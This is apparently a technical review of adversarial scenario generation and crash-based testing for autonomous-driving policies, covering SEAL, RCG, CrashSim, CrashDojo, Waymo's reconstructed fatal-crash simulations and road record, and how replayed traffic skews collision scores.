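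Including the replayed human also changes which test looks hardest. Stoler and colleagues' average success rate across the replay and the four kinds of trained policy is 41 per cent on the hard recordings and 30 per cent on CAT's attacks. For the trained policies alone, the average is 27 per cent on the hard recordings, the lowest of all five sets, and 33 per cent on CAT's attacks.

### Whether the test favours SEAL

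SafeShift ranks recordings by close encounters and by what would have happened if a driver had not reacted. SEAL's training score rewards attacks that come close and make the ego vehicle react. Stoler and colleagues describe both parts of this score as similar to measures in earlier work, including SafeShift. Selecting hard recordings with SafeShift may therefore favour the kinds of hazard that SEAL produces in training, while CAT looks only for collisions.

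The overlap is far from complete, because SafeShift also counts speed, acceleration and unusual paths, which SEAL's score leaves out, and no generator has altered the hard recordings. SEAL-trained policies also succeeded more often than CAT-trained ones on the other four sets, though by a smaller margin. In the first paper, their lead was 7 to 10 points on those four sets and 14 points on the hard recordings. In *RCG*, it was 1 to 4 points on the four sets and 7 on the hard recordings. A larger lead on scenes chosen by a related score could mean that the test favours SEAL, but it would also appear if training on SEAL's attacks prepared policies better for real danger. A fairer test would use scenes selected independently of both scores, such as scenes that human reviewers judged dangerous.

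### Realism of the attacks

Stoler and colleagues suggest that SEAL trains better policies partly because its adversaries behave more realistically. They measured realism by comparing the adversary's behaviour with that of the recorded driver it replaced. For both, they made histograms of turning rates, accelerations, and how often the vehicle left the road or hit a vehicle other than the ego vehicle. They then compared the histograms using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one histogram has to move, and how far, to match the other.

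| Test set | Turning | Acceleration | Leaving the road | Hitting others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Hard recordings | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| GOOSE attacks | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| CAT attacks | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| SEAL attacks | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

SEAL's average is 36 per cent lower than CAT's. Even unaltered recordings score above zero, because a drive that ends early cuts the other driver's record short. The turning measure is the same for all five sets, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Nearly four-fifths of SEAL's advantage over CAT comes from acceleration, which means SEAL's adversaries speed up and brake more like recorded drivers than CAT's do.

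A histogram does not show when something happened, so an adversary could brake with ordinary force at the worst possible moment and still count as realistic. Ordinary driving is also a questionable standard for judging behaviour in an emergency. In *RCG*, Stoler and colleagues stopped penalising adversaries for leaving the road, because vehicles in real crashes often do.

The three generators rank in the same order on realism and on the success of the policies trained against them, with SEAL first and GOOSE last. But they also differ in many other ways, including how they choose a path and whether the adversary reacts. Testing whether realism explains the policies' success would require changing realism alone, for example by giving SEAL's adversary more abrupt acceleration.

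## RCG, CrashSim and CrashDojo: bringing real crashes into training and testing

The hard recordings used to test SEAL come from ordinary driving. Real crashes contain behaviour missing from these recordings, such as a cyclist who never reacts to an oncoming car, or a driver who brakes too late to avoid an impact but reduces its force. Three projects from 2025 and 2026, RCG, CrashSim and CrashDojo, use crash data to make generated scenarios more realistic, but none of them tests a driving policy on a real crash.

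### Three grades of crash realism

In a recorded crash, a camera or sensor follows all the vehicles involved as they collide. The crash-prediction study *NsBM-GAT* (2025) uses drone footage of traffic from a three-year project and includes the paths of all the vehicles around each crash. Software still has to extract the paths, but the overhead view makes this fairly direct.

In a reconstructed crash, researchers infer the paths from less complete evidence, such as one roadside camera or equipment in one of the cars. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded participants' everyday driving. Scenes that companies rebuild from police-reported crashes also count as reconstructed crashes.

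The lowest grade is a generated scenario based on a scene where nothing went wrong. Crash data influences which vehicle misbehaves and how, but the crash itself does not appear.

| Data | Grade | Usable as a held-out real test? |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes filmed by drone | Recorded | Yes, if kept out of training |
| SHRP2 crashes | Reconstructed | Yes, if kept out of training |
| RCG's crashes from surveillance video | Reconstructed | Not for policies trained with RCG |
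| Attacks by RCG and CrashDojo, CrashSim's scenarios | Generated | No |

Even a realistic generated scenario cannot serve as a real test, because the danger in it still comes from the generator. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) uses reconstructed crashes properly, keeping the SHRP2 crashes out of training and using them only as an out-of-distribution test. It tested risk measures, which estimate how dangerous a situation is. Testing a driving policy would also require a route for the ego vehicle and, for most policies, a map.

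### RCG's crash dataset

For Real-world Crash Grounding (RCG), Stoler and colleagues started with about 1,000 surveillance videos from TADS, a collection made for training accident detectors. Their software outlines each road user, tracks it across frames, estimates its distance from the camera, fits a three-dimensional box around it and smooths the resulting path.

The researchers then reviewed the results by hand and discarded videos that the software could not follow well, that had too little footage before the crash, or that showed unavoidable crashes. They preferred crashes with subtle behaviour or last-moment reactions. About 144 scenarios remained, with the paths of 385 road users.

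The researchers classed 155 road users as aggressors, 162 as recipients and 68 as bystanders. They also labelled each road user's actions as safe, neutral or unsafe, according to how they changed the danger. Of 403 labels, 234 were safe, nearly all for braking or swerving. Of the 117 unsafe labels, 83 were for doing nothing. Most unsafe behaviour in these crashes was therefore a failure to react, unlike that of a CAT adversary, which steers into the ego vehicle's path.

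### How RCG picks an attack

Because 385 paths are too few to train a large model, Stoler and colleagues began with everyday Waymo recordings. They adapted the prediction model MTR to compress a road user's whole path and the surrounding traffic into a short list of numbers. They removed the map from its input because crash videos rarely come with a reliable one.

The labels for this stage depend on the difference between SafeShift's two danger scores, one for the recorded path and one for the extended path:

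$$d_i=T_i^{\text{recorded}}-T_i^{\text{extended}}$$

A driver who brakes behind a stopping car has a strongly negative difference, which counts as safe. A strongly positive difference counts as unsafe because it means the road user's actions raised the danger. Stoler and colleagues set the cut-offs to make the three classes roughly equal in size, so about a third of everyday behaviour is labelled unsafe.

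Training moved paths with the same label closer together and paths with different labels further apart. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the crash paths, but updated only a small added component because retraining the whole model made it memorise the crashes.

To choose an attack, RCG takes the usual 32 candidate paths from DenseTNT and keeps the six that come closest to the ego vehicle's recent drives. It then measures how far each of the six is from known unsafe behaviour:

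$$D_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u\in U_{ik}}\lVert v_{ik}-u\rVert$$

Here *v* is the list of numbers for candidate *i* when paired with earlier drive *k*, and *U* contains the *N* unsafe examples nearest to *v*. The adversary takes the candidate with the smallest *D*. This rule can replace the selection rule in CAT (with *N* = 15) or SEAL (with *N* = 8).

The unsafe examples appear to come from the Waymo recordings rather than the crash videos. If so, a candidate is never compared directly with a crash, and the videos only affect which paths count as similar.

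The crash videos barely changed how often a simple classifier could recover the safety label from the compressed paths. It succeeded 46.5 per cent of the time before the videos and 46.8 per cent after, where guessing would give about a third. The effect on driving was larger. Policies trained on SEAL attacks chosen by RCG succeeded in 42.8 per cent of drives on average, but only 38.4 per cent when the researchers left out the crash videos. SEAL's own selection rule gave 39.8 per cent. RCG's advantage over SEAL therefore came entirely from the videos, though these gaps are not large compared with the variation between training runs.

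### Seven tests without a crash

Stoler and colleagues tested the policies on two sets of unaltered Waymo recordings and on attacks from five generators, including both versions of RCG. Success rates in per cent, averaged over four training runs, were:

| Test set | CAT | CAT with RCG | SEAL | SEAL with RCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings | 50.5 | 52.2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Hard recordings | 29.5 | 33.2 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
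| GOOSE attacks | 36.8 | 41.2 | 39.2 | 46.0 |
| CAT attacks | 33.0 | 38.2 | 34.0 | 38.0 |
| SEAL attacks | 32.0 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 38.2 |
| CAT-with-RCG attacks | 39.2 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| SEAL-with-RCG attacks | 36.2 | 40.0 | 41.0 | 41.8 |

The reported average gain of 9.2 per cent is the mean of the 14 relative improvements in this table. In percentage points, the average gain is 3.3. Leaving out RCG's own attacks hardly changes the relative gain, so they do not inflate it. On the two sets of real recordings, the average gain is only 1.6 percentage points.

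None of the seven sets contains a real crash. The 144 reconstructed crashes influenced training but never appeared in a test.

SafeShift's scores were used both as safety labels for training RCG's model and to select the hard recordings for testing. This could favour RCG, but the results show little sign of it. On the hard recordings, SEAL gained nothing from RCG, and CAT's gain of 3.7 points has a standard error of nearly six points. The clearest change on these recordings was that SEAL's results varied less between training runs, with the standard deviation falling from 10.2 to 3.3 points.

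Averaged over the seven sets, RCG also changed the crash rate by less than one point for both CAT and SEAL. The gain in success came from fewer road departures, which fell by 3.7 points for CAT and 2.4 points for SEAL. A possible reason is that RCG's attacks are milder. The replayed human path avoided 49 per cent of CAT's attacks with RCG but only 18 per cent without it, and a policy that has more room to respond may learn to swerve less wildly.

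### What video gets wrong and what cameras miss

A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly. A 5 per cent error in the estimated distance to a car 40 metres away puts the car 2 metres out of place, which is enough to turn a collision into a near miss or the reverse.

Speed and braking suffer more, because they depend on small differences between positions. Acceleration at time *t* follows from three successive positions:

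$$a_t=\frac{x_{t+1}-2x_t+x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}\qquad\qquad \sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma_x}{\Delta t^2}$$

The second formula gives the error in acceleration if each position has an independent error of size σ*ₓ*. With ten positions a second and an error of 10 centimetres in each, the acceleration is off by about 24 metres per second squared, more than twice the hardest braking a car can manage. Smoothing removes most of this noise, but it also makes real braking look gentler and makes it harder to tell when it began.

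RCG can tolerate much of this imprecision because it needs only the general shape of a behaviour. A test needs more precision, since half a second of extra warning could be enough for a policy to avoid a crash. Stoler and colleagues call their trajectories approximate and do not report comparing them with measured positions.

The recorded crashes are also a biased sample, because fixed cameras tend to watch busy urban roads and discarding unclear footage probably removes many crashes at night or in heavy rain. Suppose a policy crashes in 40 per cent of junction scenes and 10 per cent of rear-end scenes. A test set with 80 per cent junction scenes and 20 per cent rear-end scenes would give it a crash rate of 34 per cent, but if junctions made up only 30 per cent of real crashes, the rate should be 19 per cent. Weighting results by crash statistics can correct the mix of crash types, but it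 cannot make up for crashes missing within a type, such as junction crashes in the dark.

Removing unavoidable crashes also makes sense for training, but it would make a test easier than one built from a random sample of crashes. SHRP2 does not depend on fixed cameras, but it covers only certain drivers and places.

### CrashSim: moving a crash to another road

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) uses more of what happens in a crash than RCG does. Its generator, CrashSim, transfers the movements of a driver in a SHRP2 crash to a vehicle in an ordinary nuScenes scene.

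GPT-4o, a model that reads text and images, first receives an overhead picture and a written description of the scene, along with NHTSA's statistics on how often different types of crash happen in the United States. It uses these to pick a vehicle that could plausibly become dangerous and to choose how that vehicle behaves.

CrashSim then searches the reconstructed SHRP2 crashes and near-crashes for the closest match to the current scene. It narrows the search by type of interaction, then by event, and finally by eight-second window. The first two seconds of the window must resemble the current scene, and the other six become a template for the generator. If no window is similar enough, the generator gets no template.

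The template contains no absolute positions. For each half second *j*, it gives the distance travelled, Δℓ, and the change in heading, Δθ. CrashSim replays these from the chosen vehicle's present position *p* and heading θ:

$$p_j=p_{j-1}+\Delta\ell_j\begin{bmatrix}\cos(\theta_{j-1}+\tfrac12\Delta\theta_j)\\ \sin(\theta_{j-1}+\tfrac12\Delta\theta_j)\end{bmatrix}\qquad \theta_j=\theta_{j-1}+\Delta\theta_j$$

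If the crash driver covered 5 metres, then 4, then 2.5 in successive half seconds, the template makes the chosen vehicle brake the same way from its own position. A traffic model then generates the surrounding vehicles' movements. Extra terms steer the chosen vehicle towards the template, towards the original timing of the danger and the driver's reaction, and towards a collision, and penalise it for leaving the road.

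The template makes the last seconds more realistic. Emergency responses make up 32 per cent of the crash process in the real data, 22 per cent in CrashSim's scenarios and 12 per cent in CrashSim's scenarios without the search for a matching crash. The mix of crash types is also close to the real one, with a total variation distance of 0.093, so roughly 9 per cent of scenarios would have to change type to match it exactly. Some of this agreement is built in, because CrashSim targets the crash driver's timing and GPT-4o receives the crash statistics.

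Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios, and tested five planners on it. A planner is a driving policy that outputs a path to follow. On a normalised performance scale, the gap between the best and worst planners was only 0.08 in ordinary nuScenes traffic but 0.58 on nuCrash. The learned planners mainly had more severe collisions, while the rule-based ones lost stability or failed to finish their routes. One imitation-trained planner drove smoothly but often reacted late, or not at all, when the car in front braked.

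A larger gap makes it easier to tell planners apart, but they might not rank the same way in real crashes. The scenarios also target the recorded human driver's path and stay fixed for every planner, so a planner may avoid some of them through timing alone. Peng and colleagues suggest making the traffic more reactive in later work.

They also suggest using nuCrash for training, which they have not yet done. The SHRP2 crashes would then no longer be a clean held-out test for the resulting policies, which would have been trained against movements copied from those crashes.

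### CrashDojo: a fixed manoeuvre and a reactive adversary

*CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) lets the adversary respond to the ego vehicle. Before the drive begins, the system writes a request that fixes which vehicle will attack, what manoeuvre it will make, and when. The adversary can adapt its path during the drive but cannot change manoeuvre.

To choose the request, CrashDojo lists the manoeuvres that nearby vehicles could attempt and runs seven checks on each. The checks include whether the road layout allows the manoeuvre, whether the matching crash type makes up at least 0.5 per cent of US crashes on that kind of road, and whether the manoeuvre would bring the vehicle within 2 metres of the recorded ego vehicle. CrashDojo ranks requests by fewest failed checks, then fewest unknowns, then strongest crash evidence. Crash records help decide what kind of conflict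 to stage, but unlike in CrashSim, no individual crash provides the movements.

One request tells a car in the next lane to move 2.81 metres sideways over 3.5 seconds, starting 1.4 seconds into the drive. Its target shift at time *t* is

$$y(t)=2.81\,S\!\left(\frac{t-1.4}{3.5}\right)\qquad S(u)=10u^3-15u^4+6u^5$$

which gives a smooth lane change that is half complete at 3.15 seconds. If the ego vehicle brakes at 2 seconds, this schedule stays the same. Every half second, however, a traffic model plans the adversary's path again from the vehicles' new positions.

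From the halfway point of a cut-in, CrashDojo also pushes the adversary towards contact. The push is proportional to exp(1 − 2*q*), where *q* ranges from near 0, when the vehicles are unlikely to meet, to 1, when a collision looks imminent. The push is therefore about seven times as strong in the first case as in the second.

Jing and colleagues compared CrashDojo with SAFE-SIM, an earlier generator whose adversary also adapts during the drive but follows no such request. They used 100 scenes from nuScenes and 100 from nuPlan, another dataset of recorded driving, with two learned planners and three rule-based ones. Each cell gives the SAFE-SIM figure, then the CrashDojo figure.

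| Scenes and planners | Drives in which the adversary and ego vehicle touch | Drives in which the adversary touches another vehicle | Share of time the adversary is partly off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, learned | 34.5% → 34.5% | 20.0% → 10.5% | 4.0% → 1.1% |
| nuPlan, rule-based | 9.7% → 9.7% | 26.0% → 18.7% | 5.2% → 1.8% |
| nuScenes, learned | 11.5% → 20.5% | 16.0% → 12.0% | 30.5% → 23.7% |
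| nuScenes, rule-based | 8.0% → 7.3% | 14.7% → 14.0% | 31.1% → 24.1% |

CrashDojo's main advantage is cleaner attacks rather than more successful ones. It clearly increased contact in only one group, from 23 to 41 of 200 drives, and 13 of the 18 extra contacts involved a single planner. Each figure comes from one run per scene and planner, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Many collisions in these tests did not involve the adversary. The rule-based planners on nuPlan collided with a vehicle in 59 per cent of CrashDojo's drives, but with the adversary in fewer than 10 per cent. All vehicles except the adversary and the ego vehicle repeat their recorded movements, so a planner's total crash rate here is a poor measure of how it handles the requested danger.

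The requests are also less varied than the method allows. In 164 of the 200 scenes, the adversary only changes speed, typically by braking in front of the ego vehicle, and no scene in the main comparison includes a merge.

Another experiment is relevant to whether the crash records help. With one learned planner, the adversary made contact in 23.0 per cent of drives under CrashDojo's full selection method and in 7.7 per cent when the researchers chose the attacking vehicle at random. With the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model, the figures were 14.7 and 12.3 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs. Even the larger difference may have little to do with crash data, because the full method also checks in advance which manoeuvres would bring the vehicles close together. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to run the same selection method without the crash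 evidence but with the closeness check.

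## Waymo's tests on reconstructed human crashes

Waymo has tested a driving policy on reconstructions of real crashes, which the teams behind RCG, CrashSim and CrashDojo have not done. In 2021 it tested the Waymo Driver, the complete system that runs its robotaxis, on reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where those robotaxis operate. Waymo did not compare versions trained with and without attacks, so the results don't measure how much training on attacks reduces crashes. The study does show how to build a test from real crashes, and how much the score depends on which vehicle the policy replaces.

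### From police files to simulation

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with all 107 fatal crashes recorded in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They obtained records for 92 and dropped one because the road had since changed too much. In each remaining crash, they considered only the first two road users to collide. They kept those driving a light vehicle without a trailer on a Waymo-mapped road with a speed limit of 45 mph or less. This left 91 vehicles in 72 crashes for the Waymo Driver to replace.

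An outside engineering firm rebuilt the crashes from police reports, scene diagrams, photographs, witness statements and, for some cars, event recorder data. The firm did not know the work was for Waymo or what its purpose was, so it had no reason to make the crashes easier to avoid. But each crash has only one reconstruction, although the evidence may fit several. Most of the surrounding traffic is also missing, so the Waymo Driver may have had more room to escape than a real car would have.

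Timing was a further difficulty. Suppose the original driver was doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone when another car ran a stop sign 100 metres ahead. The speeding driver would reach the junction in 3.4 seconds. The Waymo Driver, keeping to the limit, would take 5 seconds, and the other car may have left the junction by then. If so, the Waymo Driver would avoid the crash without reacting to anything, just as a policy can escape one of KING's fixed attacks by arriving late.

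Scanlon and colleagues corrected for this by working out where the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted. They then moved the Waymo Driver's starting position so that, at its normal speed, it would reach that point at the same time as the other vehicle. It started far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle. The other vehicle then followed its path without braking or swerving, which makes the test harder because real drivers often react before a crash.

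### Starting a conflict and responding to one

Scanlon and colleagues use "initiator" for the road user whose surprising action led to the crash and "responder" for the one who had to react. These labels do not assign legal fault. In 19 of the 72 crashes, the Waymo Driver replaced the initiator in one simulation and the responder in another.

The Waymo Driver has to avoid creating the danger when it is the initiator, and cope with somebody else's mistake when it is the responder. Training against attacks also gives policies practice in the responder role.

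| Role and type of crash | Simulations | Avoided | Milder | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator, all types | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder, at a junction | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Responder, pedestrian | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder, cyclist | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder, head-on | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder, struck from behind | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The perfect score as initiator is little evidence of skill in an emergency, because the Waymo Driver never needed an emergency manoeuvre. At junctions, the original initiators had run a red light or crossed without a safe gap, and several others had drifted out of their lane. The Waymo Driver avoided these crashes by stopping at the light, waiting or staying in its lane. Such mistakes kill people, so avoiding them would matter a great deal on the road.

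As the responder, the Waymo Driver avoided 32 of 39 crashes, or 82 per cent. It avoided 20 of the 32 without braking harder than 0.5 g or turning sharply, for example by slowing early. It made four other crashes milder, all of which involved someone turning left across its path. In the least improved of these, the impact speed fell from 43 to 35 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 48 to 37 per cent. In the most improved, the speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the risk from 11 to 0.7 per cent.

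Pooling the two roles would give a crash rate of 8 per cent (7 of 91), but this rate depends heavily on the mix of roles. It would be 9 per cent with equal numbers of initiators and responders, and 18 per cent with responders alone.

Scanlon and colleagues ran each simulation five times and counted the worst result, but the outcomes hardly varied. The repeats don't account for errors in the reconstructions, and the simulated sensors always performed at their typical level. Some junction crashes were avoided by small margins, so a slightly different speed or position could have changed the result.

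### An attentive human for comparison

The original drivers are a low standard, because the police reported that many of those involved were impaired. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the Waymo Driver with NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. Waymo first released the study in 2022 with the same figures, so the 2026 publication is not evidence about Waymo's current software.

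The model's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear:

$$R=a+b\,(T_2-T_1)$$

*T*₁ is when the surprising event begins, and *T*₂ is when the surprise is complete. Waymo's staff mark both by hand, following written rules. The constants *a* and *b* come from recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. A car that shoots out of a side street therefore gets a faster response than one that creeps out.

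After responding, the model brakes increasingly hard, reaching 8.3 metres per second squared in about 0.28 seconds. It also simulates swerving left and right while braking, and the best of the three outcomes counts. This makes the model somewhat better than an attentive human, because a real driver has to choose a direction without knowing which will work.

An invented example shows how much response time matters. A car travelling at 20 metres per second is 42 metres from a vehicle that has stopped across its lane. If the driver responds after 0.7 seconds and brakes as the model does, the car stops about a metre short. If the driver takes 1.0 second to respond, the car hits the vehicle at about 9 metres per second, or 20 mph.

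The comparison leaves out the three rear-end crashes and the 20 that the Waymo Driver avoided without an emergency manoeuvre. In the other 16, results were:

| | Waymo Driver | Attentive-human model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Crashes made milder | 4 | 5 |
| Crashes not made milder | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The Waymo Driver crashed in 4 of 16 scenes (25 per cent). The human model crashed in 6 of the same scenes (37.5 per cent), which suggests that they are hard. The Waymo Driver avoided two of the model's six crashes, so at least those two were avoidable.

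A difference of two crashes is small. If the Waymo Driver and the model were equally good, both crashes would still favour the Waymo Driver a quarter of the time. The injury estimates are better evidence, because the Waymo Driver had the lower estimated injury risk in all six scenes where either crashed. This was mainly because it responded earlier. The model had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact in three of its six crashes.

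The comparison covers only the emergency, because the model takes over at the Waymo Driver's speed. If a policy approached a blind junction too fast, the model would start at that speed and might crash too, so the policy would appear to match an attentive human. In one of the 16 scenes, the Waymo Driver was travelling at the speed limit and the original driver just below it. The model started at the higher speed and did not slow before the impact, so its crash carried a higher injury risk than the real one. Scanlon and colleagues suggest adding a second reference model for the driving that precedes a conflict.

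### A larger set of staged conflicts

Seventy-two crashes from one city cannot cover everything a robotaxi will encounter. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger test, with more than 13,000 scenarios, that Waymo used before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The Waymo Driver is the responder in every scenario. Waymo calls the test CAT, but it is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' training method, which is also called CAT.

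Waymo's engineers found the scenarios by listing combinations of road users, manoeuvres, road features and traffic signals, then removing those that could not cause a conflict in the service area. They checked the list against national crash databases, SHRP2, dashcam footage and Waymo's driving logs. They added situations for San Francisco, such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked truck.

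Most scenarios began as sensor recordings from a closed test track, where Waymo staged the conflict with staff or mannequins. Engineers could then change the other road users' positions or speeds to make the conflict more urgent. Where staging was too dangerous or impractical, they simulated the sensor data as well. Most of the set therefore doesn't come from real traffic, although Waymo used crash records to help choose what to stage.

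The human model also helped to choose the scenarios. Scenes in which it always fails or never fails can't distinguish a good driver from a slightly worse one. Waymo varied the model's response time and tested whether its failure rate changed by more than chance would explain. Suppose the normal model fails in 20 per cent of a group of scenes and a slower one in 30 per cent. With 100 scenes, the difference is 2.5 standard errors, which is enough. With 25, it is only 1.25, so the group would need more scenes. This method does not use the Waymo Driver's results, so it cannot favour scenes that suit the Waymo Driver.

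To pass, the Waymo Driver must do at least as well as the human model on both collisions and serious-injury events in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts. It must also do so for all vehicles combined and for all pedestrians and cyclists combined. The human model responds faster in the pedestrian and cyclist groups, which makes those harder to pass. Testing by group prevents good results with cars from offsetting poor ones with cyclists, although failures in single scenes can still be offset by good results elsewhere in the same group.

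Kusano and colleagues report that the Waymo Driver met the standard, but they give no crash rates for it or for the model, so the Waymo Driver may have passed narrowly or by a wide margin. They also leave out faults such as a failed sensor, which Waymo tests separately, and any collision with a third vehicle after the Waymo Driver swerves or stops.

Waymo checked how well its scenario set covered 419 cases from road tests with a safety driver. In each case, the Waymo Driver was responding to another road user, and simulation predicted a collision if the safety driver had not taken over. The set had nothing similar for 106 of the cases (25 per cent), including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps, but the figure suggests that a careful search through crash records and driving logs can still miss many situations.

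### The road record

Driverless mileage provides a check that does not depend on a simulator. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 3.77 per million miles, so the Waymo Driver had 82 per cent fewer. It had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

Waymo raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported. The reduction would still be about 74 per cent without that adjustment.

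The Waymo Driver had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than estimated for human drivers, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up about half of the Waymo Driver's injury crashes and a sixth of those expected of human drivers. This partly matches the Chandler simulations, in which being struck from behind was the only kind of crash that the Waymo Driver never improved.

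Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles up to 2024, the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). According to the abstract of the underlying paper, *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often.

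The measured benefit depends on which crashes are counted and which human drivers are used for comparison. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there over a longer period, after adjusting for the streets its cars use most. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage because US rules do not require companies to report it.

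Waymo's road record provides little evidence about fatal crashes, the subject of the Chandler study. At the national rate of about one death per 91 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

### Failures that human crashes leave out

The road comparison also excludes freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" on Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that incidents of this kind had happened repeatedly and that another car had tried to pass a police traffic break. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent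 hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city that had them.

The Chandler test could not have revealed this problem. It excluded freeways and required the road to match Waymo's map, whereas a construction closure changes the road. A car that drives into a closure would also count as the initiator in the Chandler study, but the 52 initiator simulations tested only mistakes that human drivers had made. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated system may start conflicts in ways that people do not, and that the reconstructed crashes cannot show how. The perfect score as initiator therefore does not rule out serious failures of other kinds.

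Scanlon and colleagues do not describe the Waymo Driver's training data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the Chandler crashes were out-of-distribution. Waymo also considers every crash it learns of for the larger scenario set its engineers use during development, so the same crashes would be a weaker test of later versions.

Waymo designed both tests, ran them in its own simulator and reported the results. Other researchers could request the same police records, rebuild the crashes and test a different driving policy on them, but they could not rerun the Waymo Driver without Waymo's software.

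## How replayed traffic and the selection of hard scenarios change the score

Few researchers have a fleet of robotaxis, so most test driving policies on recorded scenes in a simulator. They must decide how the other vehicles drive and which scenes count as hard. Either decision can change a policy's score as much as training against attacks does.

### The car behind

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second with another car 16 metres behind it at the same speed. In the recording, neither driver slowed down for the first five seconds. The policy notices a queue ahead and starts braking at once, at a gentle 2 metres per second squared. Under log replay the car behind keeps its recorded speed, so it closes a gap *g* on an ego vehicle braking at *a* in

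$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2g}{a}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times16}{2}}=4\ \text{seconds}$$

and hits it 8 metres per second faster than the ego vehicle is moving. A real driver who took a full second to respond and then braked at 3 metres per second squared would never have come closer than 13 metres. A simple crash count holds this collision against a policy that may have driven better than the human.

*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its testbed rebuilds nuScenes recordings as three-dimensional scenes and renders new camera and laser-scanner data from wherever the ego vehicle goes. Four planners that drive directly from sensor data each drove 55 scenes three times, for up to 12 seconds each time, with small changes to the starting position and speed. They made each drive once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic. After four technical failures, 656 pairs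 of drives remained.

In the reactive version, each recorded vehicle keeps to its recorded path and speed until something blocks it. The rule-based controller IDM then brakes for the obstacle, and the vehicle catches up with its recorded schedule once the road is clear.

A collision counts as the planner's fault unless the ego vehicle was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Each cell below gives the number of drives with an at-fault collision, first with replayed traffic, then with reactive traffic.

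| Planner | At fault | Not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 → 32 | 50 → 1 |
| UniAD | 26 → 29 | 52 → 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 → 32 | 58 → 8 |
| VAD | 35 → 46 | 35 → 0 |
| All | 113 → 139 | 195 → 9 |

Under replay, 39 to 47 per cent of each planner's drives ended in a collision. Most of these collisions were not the planner's fault, though a few drives seem to be counted as both at-fault and not-at-fault. Of the not-at-fault collisions with vehicles, 98 per cent were rear-end collisions. The ego vehicle had braked harder than 4 metres per second squared in the preceding two seconds in only 6 per cent, so the usual cause was slower driving than in the recording rather than sudden braking. Nearly all of these collisions disappeared when the traffic was reactive.

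At-fault collisions rose by 4 percentage points with reactive traffic, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 10. Because the interval includes zero, it does not establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that replay under-counts collisions caused by the ego vehicle. The reactive version also adds vehicles when fewer than five are moving nearby, so busier roads may account for part of any real increase.

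Raw crash counts would mislead a buyer comparing the planners, because VAD's rank depends on the type of traffic. When the two columns are added, VAD has the fewest collisions under replay (70, against 78 to 82 for the others) and the most with reactive traffic (46, against 29 to 40). AETHER's score, which does not directly penalise collisions that were the other vehicle's fault, ranks the four planners in the same order with both types of traffic.

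### Crashes caused by bad images

A planner in AETHER can also crash because the rebuilt images get worse as it leaves the recorded path. To separate these crashes from bad driving, Li and colleagues compared how well a planner's own detector finds road users on and off that path:

$$\rho(\delta)=\frac{\text{detection accuracy at a sideways distance }\delta}{\text{detection accuracy on the recorded path}}$$

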